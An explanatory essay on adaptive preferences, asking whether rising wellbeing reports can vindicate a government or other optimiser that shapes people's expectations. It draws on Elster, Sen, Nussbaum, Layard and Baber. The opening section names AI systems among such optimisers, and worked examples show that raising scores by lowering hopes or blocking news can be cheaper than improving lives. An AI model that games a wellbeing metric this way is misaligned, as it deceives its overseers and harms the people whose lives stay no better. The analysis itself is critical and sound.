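# Adaptive Preferences and the Circularity of Governing by Wellbeing Reports

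## Why a wellbeing report can rise without a better life

Subjective wellbeing is the way people experience and evaluate their own lives, and social scientists measure it by asking them. A *wellbeing report* is a person's answer to a question about how their life is going or how they feel, usually a number from 0 to 10. Most rich countries now collect such answers, and some economists want governments to aim to raise them. The best-known objection is that people who live with little often come to expect little, and may then say that they are satisfied. Philosophers call a want that has adjusted to fit a person's options an *adaptive preference*. The objection is more serious when the body that takes credit for high reports also influences what people expect, as a government does through its schools and broadcasters. It applies to any *wellbeing-optimising system*, meaning a government, a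 platform or an AI system that chooses its actions to raise a wellbeing measure.

### What the surveys ask

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, writes guidelines on these questions for national statistical offices. Its *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) divides the subject into life evaluation (a considered judgement of one's life), affect (feelings at a particular time) and eudaimonia (the sense that one is living well and doing worthwhile things).

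Surveys usually measure life evaluation by asking about life satisfaction. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) uses the question "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", which people answer from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". The OECD recommends this question for surveys with room for only one item. It also asks statistical offices to publish the share of people who answer 4 or lower, which it describes as low life satisfaction.

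The World Happiness Report ranks countries each year by their answers to the *Cantril ladder* question. Interviewers for the Gallup World Poll ask people to picture a ladder whose top step, 10, is "the best possible life for you" and whose bottom step, 0, is the worst, and to say which step they are on. Respondents decide for themselves what the best and worst possible lives would be. The report's publishers consider this a merit because people judge their lives by what matters to them, not by an expert's list of what makes a life good. But it also means that someone whose idea of the best possible life becomes more modest moves up the ladder even if nothing around them has changed.

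Questions about daily feelings call for less reflection than life evaluations do. The OECD asks people to rate how happy, worried, calm and sad they felt yesterday, from 0 for not at all to 10 for all of the time. Any one person's yesterday may have been unusual, so the OECD reserves these questions for surveys of at least 2,000 people, preferably 5,000. The World Happiness Report leaves feelings out of its ranking because they mostly reflect the day's events, while life evaluations reflect the circumstances of a whole life.

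Even the two kinds of life evaluation can disagree. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compares life satisfaction with the ladder across three international surveys. The Global Flourishing Study put both questions to the same people in 22 countries in 2023, and the two country rankings correlated at just under 0.6, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Egypt came near the top on life satisfaction and near the bottom on the ladder. In the Gallup poll, the correlation was 0.92. The paper finds that the links between individual answers and life circumstances are steadier than the rankings, so the disagreement is more of a problem for ranking countries than for research on what makes people satisfied.

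Governments have quickly adopted measures of wellbeing. By 2023, according to the OECD, close to 90 per cent of its members collected data on life satisfaction in nationally representative surveys. Officials use the data to follow trends that GDP misses, catch early signs of ill health or unrest, and inform budgets and cost-benefit analysis. *A happy choice* (Frijters, Clark and colleagues, 2020) proposes making wellbeing the goal of government and defining it by citizens' own evaluations, out of respect for their political agency.

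### Sour grapes, aspirations and the answer scale

In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a trellis. He cannot reach them, so he declares them too green and fit only for boors. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016) uses the fox as a model of adaptive preferences to criticize the form of utilitarianism that judges whether a social choice is just by how well it satisfies individual wants. A utilitarian who considers only the fox's present wants finds no loss in keeping the grapes from him, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so because he is convinced he will never have them. Elster concludes that the fox's preferences can hardly justify the arrangement that produced them.

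Ingrid Robeyns points out in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that, for Elster, this change happens unconsciously and relieves the discomfort of wanting what one cannot get. She also notes that he defines it only by how the preference arose, so his definition leaves open whether the fox is worse off. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum add a separate standard of a good life, by which a hungry person who has learned to be content is still badly off.

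People's wellbeing reports depend on their preferences and also on the standard they judge their lives against, their *aspiration*. *Aspiration adaptation* occurs when this standard rises or falls as circumstances change. A farmer whose harvest never varies might at first hope for an irrigation pump and rate her life at 5. After ten years of being refused one, she no longer thinks about the pump, the same harvest seems good enough to her, and she sincerely rates her life at 7.

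A *scale shift* is a change in how someone uses the answer scale when neither their life nor their standard has changed. Suppose the farmer still wants the pump just as much and feels no better, but has heard of a famine two valleys away. She now reserves the low numbers for people who are starving and rates her own life a 7.

Survey data show the same rise from 5 to 7 in both versions of the story, and researchers disagree about which version is more common. In a 2024 presentation, *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik describe two possibilities. On the *hedonic treadmill*, happiness itself is relative to a benchmark and changes whenever the benchmark does. Under *rescaling*, happiness can rise while the answers stay flat, because people change what they mean by the numbers from 0 to 10. Their 2026 paper of the same title addresses the Easterlin paradox, the finding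 that a country's average reports don't rise with its income over the long run. They use people's ratings of their past and present lives to correct archival American data for rescaling, and find that wellbeing rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s. They also use rescaling to explain why Ukrainians report about as much life satisfaction now as before the war. The size of the correction depends on their starting assumption of rescaling, whereas most researchers start from the treadmill.

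Fabian similarly suggests, in *Adaptation or Scale-Norming?*, that when people's answers return to their old level soon after a shock, they may have changed how they use the scale. Most researchers infer instead that people have got used to the shock. Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues (2022), in *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, list eight explanations of adaptation from the literature, including changed aspirations and norms of modesty or gratitude. Such norms could lead people to give a contented answer whatever they feel.

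### Four policies and the numbers they produce

A deliberately crude formula keeps the three influences apart:

report = 5 + (outcome − aspiration) + scale shift

The outcome is how well a person's life is going in matters such as food, health and schooling, scored from 0 to 10. The aspiration is the outcome the person would regard as good enough, so someone whose outcome equals their aspiration answers 5. The formula is an illustration, and real answers may not change one for one with any of its terms. A person who starts with an outcome of 4, an aspiration of 4 and no scale shift reports 5.

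Policy A builds clinics and a clean water supply, and the outcome rises to 6. Policy B leaves services as they are and blocks broadcast news of better-off regions until the aspiration falls to 2. Policy C opens secondary schools. The outcome rises to 6, but families now see what is possible and the aspiration rises to 7. Economists call such people frustrated achievers. Policy D moves the wellbeing survey from web forms to telephone interviews, and answers shift by 2.

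| | Outcome | Aspiration | Outcome − aspiration | Scale shift | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Policy A | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Policy B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Policy C | 6 | 7 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| Policy D | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 7 |

By reported wellbeing, A, B and D are equal and C is worst, below the starting point. By outcomes, A and C tie for best, and B and D produce no improvement. The OECD would even count people under C as having low life satisfaction, although their outcomes are two points better than under B or D.

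Policy D is less far-fetched than it may look. The OECD notes that people interviewed by telephone give higher answers on average than people interviewed in person, and that web surveys tend to produce lower ones, though perhaps not by much. Two points would be a large effect for a change of survey method alone, but differences between whole surveys can come close to it. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* compared life satisfaction in the World Values Survey and the Gallup poll, using a nearly identical question and survey years matched as closely as the data allowed, and found that African countries averaged 1.8 points higher in the World Values Survey.

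A statistician who has only the reports cannot tell why they changed. The change in the report equals the change in outcome, minus the change in aspiration, plus the change in scale shift, which is one equation with three unknowns. Separate data on outcomes, such as children's height or test scores, would show that policies B and D did not change conditions. But the data would not distinguish B from D, because a fall of 2 in aspiration and a shift of 2 in the scale raise the report by the same amount.

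Lowering people's aspirations can be a cheaper way to raise their wellbeing reports than improving their outcomes. Suppose that raising the outcome by one point costs 3 million, lowering the aspiration by one point costs 2 million, and the government has 6 million to spend. Spending it all on outcomes raises the report from 5 to 7, while spending it all on lowering aspirations raises it to 8. A government that maximises reports will therefore lower aspirations, even if no official wants people to hope for less. Officials need only try several programmes, keep those after which the average report rose, and cut the rest, with Policy C among the first to go.

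Whether policy B has helped anyone depends on what wellbeing is. If wellbeing consists in being satisfied with one's life, the table's fourth column is the relevant one, and B has helped people as much as A has. If it consists in the outcome, B has not helped them at all. Only policy D's gain is spurious on both views.

### The circularity and its two readings

*Circularity* is the mistake of using a judgment that a system helped to produce as evidence for that system. Critics can raise this objection against a government that relies on wellbeing reports.

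1. The government cites rising wellbeing reports as evidence that it serves people well.
2. The reports depend on people's aspirations and on their use of the scale, as well as on outcomes.
3. The government's own actions shape people's aspirations and their use of the scale.
4. So the reports can rise through the government's influence when people's lives have not improved.
5. So the rise does not, by itself, support the government's claim.

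The argument depends on the factual claims in steps 2 and 3. If governments had little influence over what people expect, step 4 would describe a mere possibility that officials could reasonably ignore. The conclusion removes one piece of evidence for the government's claim but does not show that the claim is false. Under policy A the claim is true, though it has to be supported by other evidence.

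People who accept step 5 may mean different things by it. On the *evidential reading*, the reports are poor evidence of wellbeing, and Policy D is a clear example. Better measurement could in principle solve this problem. If statisticians could estimate the scale shift and subtract it, the report under D would fall back to 5. Prati and Senik apply a correction of this kind to the American data.

On the *justification reading*, people under policy B may be exactly as satisfied as they report, but their satisfaction does not show that the power that lowered their hopes is legitimate. Better surveys cannot repair that inference, because the error is not in the surveys. Elster's complaint about the fox is of this kind, since he never suggests that the fox misreports his wants. An economist who equates wellbeing with satisfaction can therefore accept the 7 under policy B as accurate and still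 refuse to count it in the government's favour. Someone who equates wellbeing with outcomes will object to B on both readings.

### Which influence disqualifies

An earlier version of the argument concerned consumer goods. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) attacked economists who defended ever-higher output by saying that it satisfied people's wants. He argued that advertising and the example of neighbours create many of those wants, and that production cannot be justified by satisfying wants it has created. He compared these economists to someone who campaigns for more hospital beds without noticing that the town doctor is running over pedestrians to keep the beds full. In the formula, outcome and aspiration each rise by 2, so the report stays at 5.

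Galbraith did not object to wants merely because their origin was strange. If demons filled a man every morning with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots, he thought, there would be every reason to applaud supplying those goods. This defence fails if the man cultivated the demons himself and each purchase stirs them up further.

Friedrich Hayek, in a 1961 essay reprinted in *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025), accepted Galbraith's premise that suppliers help create wants, but called it a non sequitur to conclude that such wants count for little. He wrote that our innate wants probably stop at food, shelter and sex, and that we learn the rest from the people around us. Nobody wants novels before novels exist, and schools try to teach children to like poetry. If a want counted for little because the supplier had helped to create it, literature would be worthless. Hayek did concede that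 Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thought none could, because producers compete with one another to influence consumers, and because the example of fellow consumers would soon offset any one seller's pressure.

Hayek's reply to Galbraith has force because advertisers do compete. It is much weaker where one body runs the schools, licenses the broadcasters and commissions the survey, because that body has few rivals and the neighbours whose example Hayek relied on have been listening to the same broadcasts. His emphasis on deliberate control is also irrelevant to the evidential reading of the circularity, since an accidental change in aspirations distorts the figures as much as a planned one. On the justification reading, it may matter a great deal whether officials meant to lower people's hopes.

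Every government shapes its citizens' expectations. Vaccination leads parents to expect that their children will live, and schooling leads children to expect better work than their parents had. Anyone who objects that a government shaped the wellbeing reports it cites must therefore explain which kinds of influence disqualify a report. Policy B might be at fault because officials hid facts, or because people would reject the influence once they understood it. Elster connects the question with freedom. Without such an explanation, the objection would prevent any government from citing its citizens' approval. It would also prevent critics from citing citizens' discontent, because the government influenced the 4 under policy C as much as the 7 under policy B.

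## The capability view: contentment under deprivation does not show that people are well

Critics of governing by wellbeing reports would not have to sort good influences from bad ones if they had a standard that did not depend on what people say about their lives. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum propose one that judges a society by people's *capabilities*, meaning their real opportunities to do or be something valuable, such as being well nourished, being able to read, or taking part in politics. Their argument for it begins with how deprived people come to terms with their circumstances.

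### How adapted desires hide a loss

Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, argues that people who have long lived with inequality may be used to it, know of no alternative, have lost hope of one, or think the existing order is right. It then makes sense for them to enjoy small mercies and want only what seems within reach, because wanting more would bring frustration. Sen calls this "cutting desires to shape". A wellbeing measure based on satisfaction will undercount what these people lack, although they are as hungry or overworked as ever.

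The undercount does harm when officials use it to set priorities. Suppose again that people report 5 plus their outcome minus their aspiration, and that a ministry can build one clinic. In a remote village the outcome is 3 and the aspiration 2, so people report 6. In a village on the main road the outcome is 5 and the aspiration 6, so people report 4. A ministry that helps the least satisfied will build on the main road. The remote village gets nothing, people there have no reason to hope for more, and next year's survey supports the same decision. A strict utilitarian would compare the gain from each clinic instead of the starting levels. But if both clinics raised reports equally, the remote village would still have no priority, though it is worse off.

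Adaptation can also make deprivation worse. Sen writes that acute inequalities often survive by "making allies out of the deprived", and he traces one way this happens in households. Husband and wife both gain from cooperating but have opposed interests in dividing the proceeds. In John Nash's solution to such bargains, they choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over what each would have if cooperation failed. Sen objects that Nash assumes people's interests are clear to them, and adds that someone who gives little weight to her own wellbeing will tend to get a worse deal.

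He specifies only the direction of this effect, but an example shows how it could work. A couple divides 10 kilos of rice, and neither gets any if they can't agree. If each cares only about their own share, Nash's solution gives them 5 kilos each. Now suppose the wife counts every kilo her husband eats as a quarter of a kilo of her own, while he still counts only his share. If her share is x, Nash's solution now maximises (10 − x) × (x + (10 − x)/4), which gives her 3⅓ kilos and him 6⅔. By her own reckoning, this is worth 3⅓ + 1⅔ = 5, the same as the equal split was worth when she counted only her own share, so she would report no loss despite eating a third less.

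Sen separates a person's wellbeing from her *agency*, her success in pursuing whatever goals she has. This answers the objection that nothing has gone wrong because she cares about her husband and has what she values. A woman who puts her family first may succeed as an agent and still be badly nourished. The distinction matters for surveys because observers of rural India have found that a typical woman, asked about her personal welfare, may not understand the question or may answer it for her whole family. Sen rejects some scholars' inference that the idea of personal welfare does not apply in such societies. He argues that these perceptions vary within traditional societies, that politics and paid work can change them quickly, and that illness harms people whether or not they think of themselves as having separate interests.

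### The widows near Calcutta and the brick-kiln worker

Sen's best-known evidence is a 1944 survey by the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health, conducted near Calcutta the year after the Great Bengal Famine. Lal and Seal (1949) published it as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) gives the figures that Sen used. Of the widowers, 45.6 per cent described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows. No widow chose "indifferent", which Sen considers the more subjective answer. Yet Indian widows tend to be especially deprived in health and nutrition. Sen concluded that quiet acceptance of a bad fate reduces the dissatisfaction people express, and that utilitarians who add up satisfactions legitimize this distortion.

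The gap is enormous, but the figures do not include medical examinations of the same widows and widowers, so Sen's reading relies on what is generally true of widows. Later Indian research has compared people's own reports with diagnostic tests for particular diseases. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, found that the reports substantially understate both hypertension and lung disease. According to *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, richer Indians report more illness than poorer ones, although death rates and life expectancy suggest that the richer are healthier.

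These findings show that self-reports can miss deprivation, but they are weaker evidence that lowered desires are the reason. Hypertension often has no symptoms, so people who have never had a blood pressure test may not know they have it, and wealthier people see doctors more often. A widow may also say she is well because she thinks it improper to complain. Besides, the Calcutta survey asked about health, not satisfaction with life. Good health is one of the things Sen wants governments to track, so his example is a reason to be wary of measuring capabilities by questionnaire.

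Nussbaum's central cases are women in India whose lives she describes in more detail than a survey could. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. She neither complained nor protested. At home, her husband spent his earnings on himself, while she supported the children with her wages and did all the housework. She did not see this as wrong, only as how things were, and she did not long for something else. Yet she fiercely defended her bodily integrity. Nussbaum contrasts her with Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti always thought the abuse was bad, but for a long time she did not think it violated her rights.

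Nussbaum also talked with severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme to raise awareness, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not consider themselves malnourished. Afterwards they were much more discontented and pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They would not have gone back to their old way of living. In Nussbaum's account, the women first saw that their situation was bad, and then that they had a right, as citizens, to a better one.

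None of these women gave a life satisfaction score, and Jayamma might have given a low one despite her silence, since people can be resigned without being content. Some philosophers reply that such a woman's preferences haven't adapted, and that she is making the best of poor options.

### Two arguments about adaptation

Sen's examples support two different complaints, which van der Deijl (2017), in *The Measurement of Wellbeing in Economics*, sets out as separate arguments. The *axiological* argument concerns what wellbeing is:

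1. Some deprived people are genuinely happy.
2. Their wellbeing is not correspondingly high.
3. So happiness and wellbeing are different things.

The *epistemic* argument concerns what surveys can detect:

1. Deprived people are not happy.
2. They report that they are.
3. So reported happiness is a bad indicator of happiness.

Van der Deijl finds support for both arguments in Sen, who says in one book that happiness is too shallow a criterion of wellbeing and in another that our perceptions can blind us to our deprivations. The conclusions of both arguments may be true, but their opening premises cannot both be true of the same person at the same time.

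Better measurement can answer only the epistemic argument. An instrument that recorded happiness without error would give officials the correct figure, and they could act on it if Jayamma was unhappy. But if it showed that she was happy, anyone who accepts the axiological argument would still deny that her life was going well.

Van der Deijl himself considers the axiological argument weak. Deprived people fall ill, lose relatives early and die young, so he doubts that many are as happy as the first premise requires. He also argues that the second premise begs the question, because people who think that wellbeing consists in happiness will not share the intuition behind it. They can cite Buddhists, Epicureans and Stoics who recommended wanting less. This is a fair objection to using Sen's examples to persuade hedonists, but hedonists also rely on an intuition when they judge that a contented,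 malnourished widow is doing well.

Van der Deijl prefers the epistemic argument, which he bases on differences in how people use the answer scale. He borrows a thought experiment from the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Didier Blanchet, in which Europe stagnates for a century while North America's income per head grows tenfold and its life expectancy doubles. Europeans would surely revise their idea of the best possible life and report less satisfaction. The example makes a persuasive case that their standards would change, but it leaves open whether they would really be less happy or would only describe the same happiness with lower numbers. Van der Deijl's argument requires the second. Economists disagree about the same question when they choose between the hedonic treadmill and rescaling.

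Even on his preferred reading, researchers may not be able to measure the error. They usually validate wellbeing surveys by checking that the answers correlate with things like unemployment, facial expressions and suicide risk. Van der Deijl points out that *perceived* happiness would correlate with these too, so the checks cannot show how far it departs from actual happiness. Differences in people's standards may average out when researchers compare groups that have adapted in the same way, but probably not when they compare, say, Latin Americans and Europeans, who grew up with different expectations.

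Teschl and Comim (2005), in *Adaptive Preferences and Capabilities*, compare the capability critique with psychologists' research on adaptation. They conclude that adaptation can be good as well as bad and that the critics took a narrow view of it, though they don't think wellbeing surveys are immune to the criticism. They suggest the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's "objective happiness", which adds up people's feelings at each moment, as a subjective measure more in keeping with the capability approach. This might reduce the effect of shifting standards on an overall verdict, but it has no bearing on the axiological argument, since a person with few opportunities can have many pleasant moments.

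### Public reasoning or a stated list

Sen and Nussbaum both want governments to consider what people can do and be, not just how satisfied they are. A *functioning* is something a person achieves, such as being well nourished, and a *capability* is the opportunity to achieve it. Someone who fasts and someone who starves are equally undernourished, but only the first could have eaten. On this view, lacking that opportunity matters in itself, whether or not the person minds. Nussbaum writes that even if we could reliably adapt people to a very low standard of living, this would not settle what is good or right.

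The two disagree about who decides which capabilities matter. Sen notes that functionings are diverse and have no common unit, so somebody has to evaluate them. He wants people to question attitudes they may hold only because they have never questioned tradition, and thinks political change can make them do so. He has never endorsed a fixed list of central capabilities, and leaves it to public reasoning to choose and weight them.

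Nussbaum defends a list of capabilities, which she offers as a basis for constitutional guarantees that citizens could demand of any government. She argues that nobody can identify harmful adaptation without such a list. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she gave up the ambition when she saw that it was out of reach. This matches Elster's example of the fox and the grapes, but it did her no harm. Jayamma's acceptance of unequal pay was harmful because people have a right to expect fair treatment at work. Nussbaum also discusses videos that a women's organisation in Ahmedabad used to give poor women confidence. She argues that violent pornography changes how women see themselves too, and that we call only the first kind of change progress because we already value self-respect and economic independence. She thinks Sen relies on a list in practice, since the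 adaptations that trouble him all concern basic goods.

### Does this escape the circularity?

The capability view largely avoids this circularity for things that governments can measure without relying on self-reports. Persuading people to expect less will not lower infant mortality or make children taller. But an overall score also needs weights, and a powerful system can influence those. Suppose a country scores 8 out of 10 on health and 2 on political voice. With equal weights, its overall score is 5. After years of schooling and broadcasting that present politics as distasteful and best left to officials, a sincere public consultation gives health a weight of 0.9 and political voice 0.1. The overall score rises to 7.4, although nobody's opportunities have changed.

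Adaptive preferences are a serious problem for public reasoning. Nussbaum reports an argument by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that if legal rules help to create preferences, those preferences cannot justify the rules. The argument applies equally to a public's judgement of which opportunities are valuable. Sen's supporters can reply that open discussion corrects itself, because citizens can hear foreign examples and dissent and change their minds. That is a good reply where the press is free and opposition is legal, but a system that controls what people hear weakens this safeguard before the discussion starts.

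A stated list of capabilities resists this kind of pressure, because a government cannot remove a constitutionally protected entry by persuading its citizens to give it up. But someone has to write the list, and others must decide what each entry requires. A government can choose the opportunities it already provides, and outsiders may impose their own values. Basu, in *Who Secures Women's Capabilities in Martha Nussbaum's Quest for Social Justice?*, complains that Western feminist universalism has been presumptuous in condemning non-Western practices.

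Nussbaum answers the charge that feminists like her are brainwashing women who already had their own ideas. She replies that suspicion of deformed preferences has deep roots in liberal thought, from Adam Smith and Kant to Mill and Rawls. Tradition and intimidation can weaken even people's desire for basic liberties, so refusing to criticise existing desires may serve democracy badly. Her list of capabilities also makes opportunities the goal and leaves people free not to use them. She gives desire a limited role in justifying the list, which she expects to largely match what people would want if they were informed, unafraid and sure of their own worth.

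That last reply brings some of the circularity back. The women of Andhra Pradesh endorsed their new lives after a government programme had changed how they saw the old ones, so the government cannot treat their endorsement as independent support. Nussbaum does not need that endorsement to show that clean water is good for people, because dirty water harms people's health whatever they think of it. Political voice and equal standing are harder cases, because the evidence that people need them comes more from what people say once they have had them. A powerful system also has more to gain from persuading citizens that they don't need them.

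## The view that people's own reports remain the best judge

Someone has to write a list of capabilities and set the weights for any score built from it. Defenders of wellbeing reports would leave both jobs to the people whose lives are being assessed. The economist Richard Layard, in *The Greatest Happiness Principle*, defines a good society as one where people are as happy as possible and as few as possible are miserable. He thinks that Enlightenment thinkers were right about this but knew too little about what causes happiness to act on it, and that thirty years of research have since filled much of the gap. The principle is Jeremy Bentham's, and in a talk published by Brookings (2012) Layard said he was "always a Benthamite".

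Frijters, Layard and colleagues turn the principle into a rule for budgets. Officials estimate how much each policy adds to life satisfaction and divide that by its net cost. They fund the policy with the highest ratio first and work down until the money runs out. The ratio of the last policy funded becomes the threshold for new proposals. The unit of benefit is the WELLBY, one point of life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. The rule assumes that a rise from 3 to 4 is as large as a rise from 7 to 8, and that one person's 6 means the same as another's.

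### What the reports track

The case for the rule starts with evidence that people's own answers carry information. When friends, relatives, interviewers or strangers listening to a recorded interview guess how satisfied someone is, their guesses tend to agree with that person's answer. Workers with low job satisfaction are more likely to quit later, and dissatisfied spouses are more likely to separate. When researchers exposed volunteers to a cold virus, those who had reported more positive emotions were less likely to fall ill. Frijters and colleagues also collect estimates of how much particular changes affect life satisfaction, and they express high confidence in all of the following British figures.

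| Change | Effect on life satisfaction (0 to 10) |
|---|---|
| Good to poor physical health (self-rated) | −1.08 |
| Depression to full mental health | +0.71 |
| Employment to unemployment | −0.46 |
| Partnered to separated | −0.40 |
| Single to partnered | +0.28 |
| Doubling of household income | +0.14 |
| One extra year of compulsory schooling | −0.03 |

Losing a job lowers satisfaction about three times as much as doubling one's income raises it. Researchers using a British survey that followed the same adults over time could explain only 19 per cent of the differences in satisfaction. Diagnosed depression or anxiety accounted for 46 per cent of the explained differences, and income for 10 per cent. Frijters and colleagues conclude that governments should spend more on mental health and relationships.

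The evidence is good but addresses only part of the objection. These studies compare people with one another or follow individuals through a change, so they cannot detect an influence that affects everybody. If a government's broadcasts added two points to every answer in the country, the unemployed would still report 0.46 less than they would if employed, and every correlation would stay the same. In addition, the largest figure in the table links two self-reports, and a person who has learned not to complain may rate both her health and her life too highly.

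The schooling estimate comes from Britain's 1972 decision to raise the school-leaving age. A treasury following the budget rule would count that reform as a small loss, even before considering its cost. The estimate does not show whether pupils' hopes exceeded their prospects, as they do under policy C, or whether the extra year was no use to them.

### Who sets the weights

More than 70 per cent of OECD countries now track progress with a dashboard, a set of separate indicators for things like income, health and safety. In *Using Subjective Well-Being as a Headline Indicator in Dashboards*, Burger, Courchesne and colleagues (2026) argue that a dashboard without a headline indicator lets politicians point to whichever indicator has improved. Combining the indicators into one index doesn't solve the problem, because experts then choose the weights. Burger and colleagues would put life satisfaction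 at the top and list the conditions that support it underneath.

They also argue that people notice things that experts leave out. When higher food prices push up household spending, an official might mistake this for a higher standard of living, while the families would report the strain. American women report less happiness than they did in the 1970s, although the pay gap has narrowed. Some researchers blame longer total hours of paid work and housework, though nobody has established the cause. Burger and colleagues treat this as a case where expert measures miss something. But women could equally have come to expect more, in which case their lower reported happiness would not be evidence that their lives had got worse.

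Frijters and colleagues defend the weighting with an experiment in which people chose between pairs of imagined lives, such as one with more income and less sleep. In all but one of the 17 choices, at most a quarter of people picked the option they expected to make them less happy. Among students, expected happiness alone explained 38 per cent of the variation in choices, and adding eleven other aims, including social status and a sense of purpose, raised this only to 41 per cent. So happiness seems to matter more to people than any other single aim the researchers asked about. But the choices were hypothetical, and expecting to be happy is different from giving a high rating in a survey.

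The most careful version of the argument gives people narrower authority. Barrington-Leigh (2021), in *Life satisfaction and sustainability*, calls respondents "sole experts" on how their present circumstances feel, but grants that they cannot reliably predict how a change would affect them. Statisticians then compare many people in different circumstances to estimate how much each condition contributes to satisfaction, and these estimates can serve as weights for an index built entirely from objective conditions.

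Such an index would not rise under policy B, which blocks news of better-off regions until people expect less, because outcomes do not change, whatever people tell the survey. This is the best answer that defenders of reports have to the circularity, but the weights still depend on what people have learned to expect. Suppose two provinces differ only in political voice, which is 8 in the first and 2 in the second. If everyone thinks 5 would be good enough, people report 8 in the first province and 2 in the second, and voice gets a weight of 1. Now suppose that schools and broadcasters have taught people in each province to expect what they have. Everyone reports 5, and voice gets a weight of 0. Barrington-Leigh would let the data suggest which indicators to drop, so voice might disappear from the index altogether. He says that the process needs interpretation and public debate, and an alert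 analyst might object, but she would have to do so on grounds other than the reports.

### The hedonist reply

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. On this view, a deprived widow who really feels content is doing well in the way that matters, however she came to feel that way.

A hedonist can also doubt that deep adaptation is common. Burger and colleagues say that Sen's worry may not matter in practice, since homeless people typically report lower wellbeing than others, though not in every culture or area of life. They add that it is paternalistic to say that homeless people should be unhappy, and mention religious ascetics who live on alms. Ascetics are a poor example because they chose their poverty, and Sen's worry is about people who had no choice. A low average among homeless people is also consistent with many of them having partly adapted.

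Medicine gives the hedonist a stronger argument. Psychotherapy often changes how a patient sees her life without changing the rest of it, and nobody dismisses her recovery because the health service brought it about. Frijters and colleagues include treatment for mental illness and the teaching of emotional skills among the most promising policies available. If changing someone's outlook in a clinic benefits her, critics have to explain why changing it under policy B does not. They could reasonably answer that the patient asked for help and knows what the therapist is doing. But a strict hedonist can give this difference no weight of its own, because it has nothing to do with how she feels afterwards.

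The hedonist may have to prefer censorship to clinics even after counting the extra years of life that clinics provide. Burger and colleagues describe a WELLBY measure that multiplies average satisfaction by life expectancy. Suppose people report 5 and live to 60, which gives 300 WELLBYs per lifetime. With the costs assumed earlier, spending 6 million on clinics raises the report to 7. If it also adds six years of life, the total is 7 × 66 = 462. Spending the same 6 million on lowering people's hopes raises the report to 8, for a total of 8 × 60 = 480. Lowering hopes therefore gains 30 WELLBYs per person for each million spent, against 27 for the clinics, which would have to add almost nine years of life to match it. The numbers are invented, but the budget rule allows this result.

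A hedonist can reply that censorship does other harm. People who never hear about better treatment elsewhere make worse decisions, and rulers who control the news tend to abuse the power. These harms would often be reason enough to reject censorship. But they are all side effects, and if officials found a way to lower people's hopes without causing them, the hedonist would have to approve.

### The preference reply

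The philosopher Harriet Baber also defends people's own standards, but she thinks wellbeing is getting what one prefers, given adequate information. Nussbaum had argued that this view cannot explain what is wrong when poverty and oppression deform people's preferences, and that it gives no reason to work for change. Baber answers that the women in Nussbaum's examples do not prefer their lives to better ones. They would choose something better if they had the option and knew about it, and they are badly off because they don't.

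Suppose Jayamma, the brick-kiln worker, would rank equal pay first, her present job second and no job third. She takes the job and keeps quiet because equal pay is not on offer. Her silence shows only that she prefers the job to unemployment, and her unmet preference for equal pay is a reason to change the kiln's rules. Baber adds that even people who have acquired a taste for bad conditions are typically better off if they get what they now want, because taking it away would remove that satisfaction without giving them a better alternative.

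Policy B is easier to condemn on this view than on hedonism. People who have stopped hoping for clinics because they never hear of them would presumably still prefer clinics if they knew, so the policy leaves them no better off. But Baber's argument gives little support to satisfaction surveys. A person can report 7 while lacking many things she would prefer, and the life satisfaction question does not cover what she would choose from a wider set of options. A government that accepted the argument would need another way to find that out.

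Giving people information also does not undo every influence on their preferences. A man whose schooling taught him to despise politics may understand what voting involves and still not want to vote. Baber's second point is plausible as advice about how to treat him now, since forcing him to vote would probably do him little good, but it is much less plausible as a defence of his schooling.

### Soma and the experience machine

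In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the state conditions each class from before birth to like its allotted work, and hands out soma, a drug that removes whatever unhappiness remains. One of its rulers boasts that people get what they want and never want what they can't get. In a wellbeing survey, they would sincerely report very high scores. If soma had no side effects, a hedonist would have to agree that its users were doing well. Someone who equates wellbeing with satisfied preferences would find it hard to disagree, because people there have been conditioned to want nothing else.

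Hedonism and preference theory differ on Robert Nozick's experience machine. In his 1974 thought experiment, a person floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain and believes that she is making friends or writing a great novel. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in, because they want to do these things as well as have the experience of doing them. According to *In Defense of Happiness*, nearly all critics of hedonism cite the example. A preference theorist can explain the refusal by saying that a woman who wants friends and has only simulated ones lacks what she wants, even though she doesn't know it and would report a 10. A hedonist must say that she lacks nothing, and attribute the refusal to distrust of the machine or duties to people outside it.

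Kraut (2024) offers a middle view, that a good life consists of experiences richer than pleasure, such as exploring ideas, feeling loved and having a sense of accomplishment. This would exclude the blank contentment of soma, but not obviously the experiences produced by a machine good enough to make someone feel loved.

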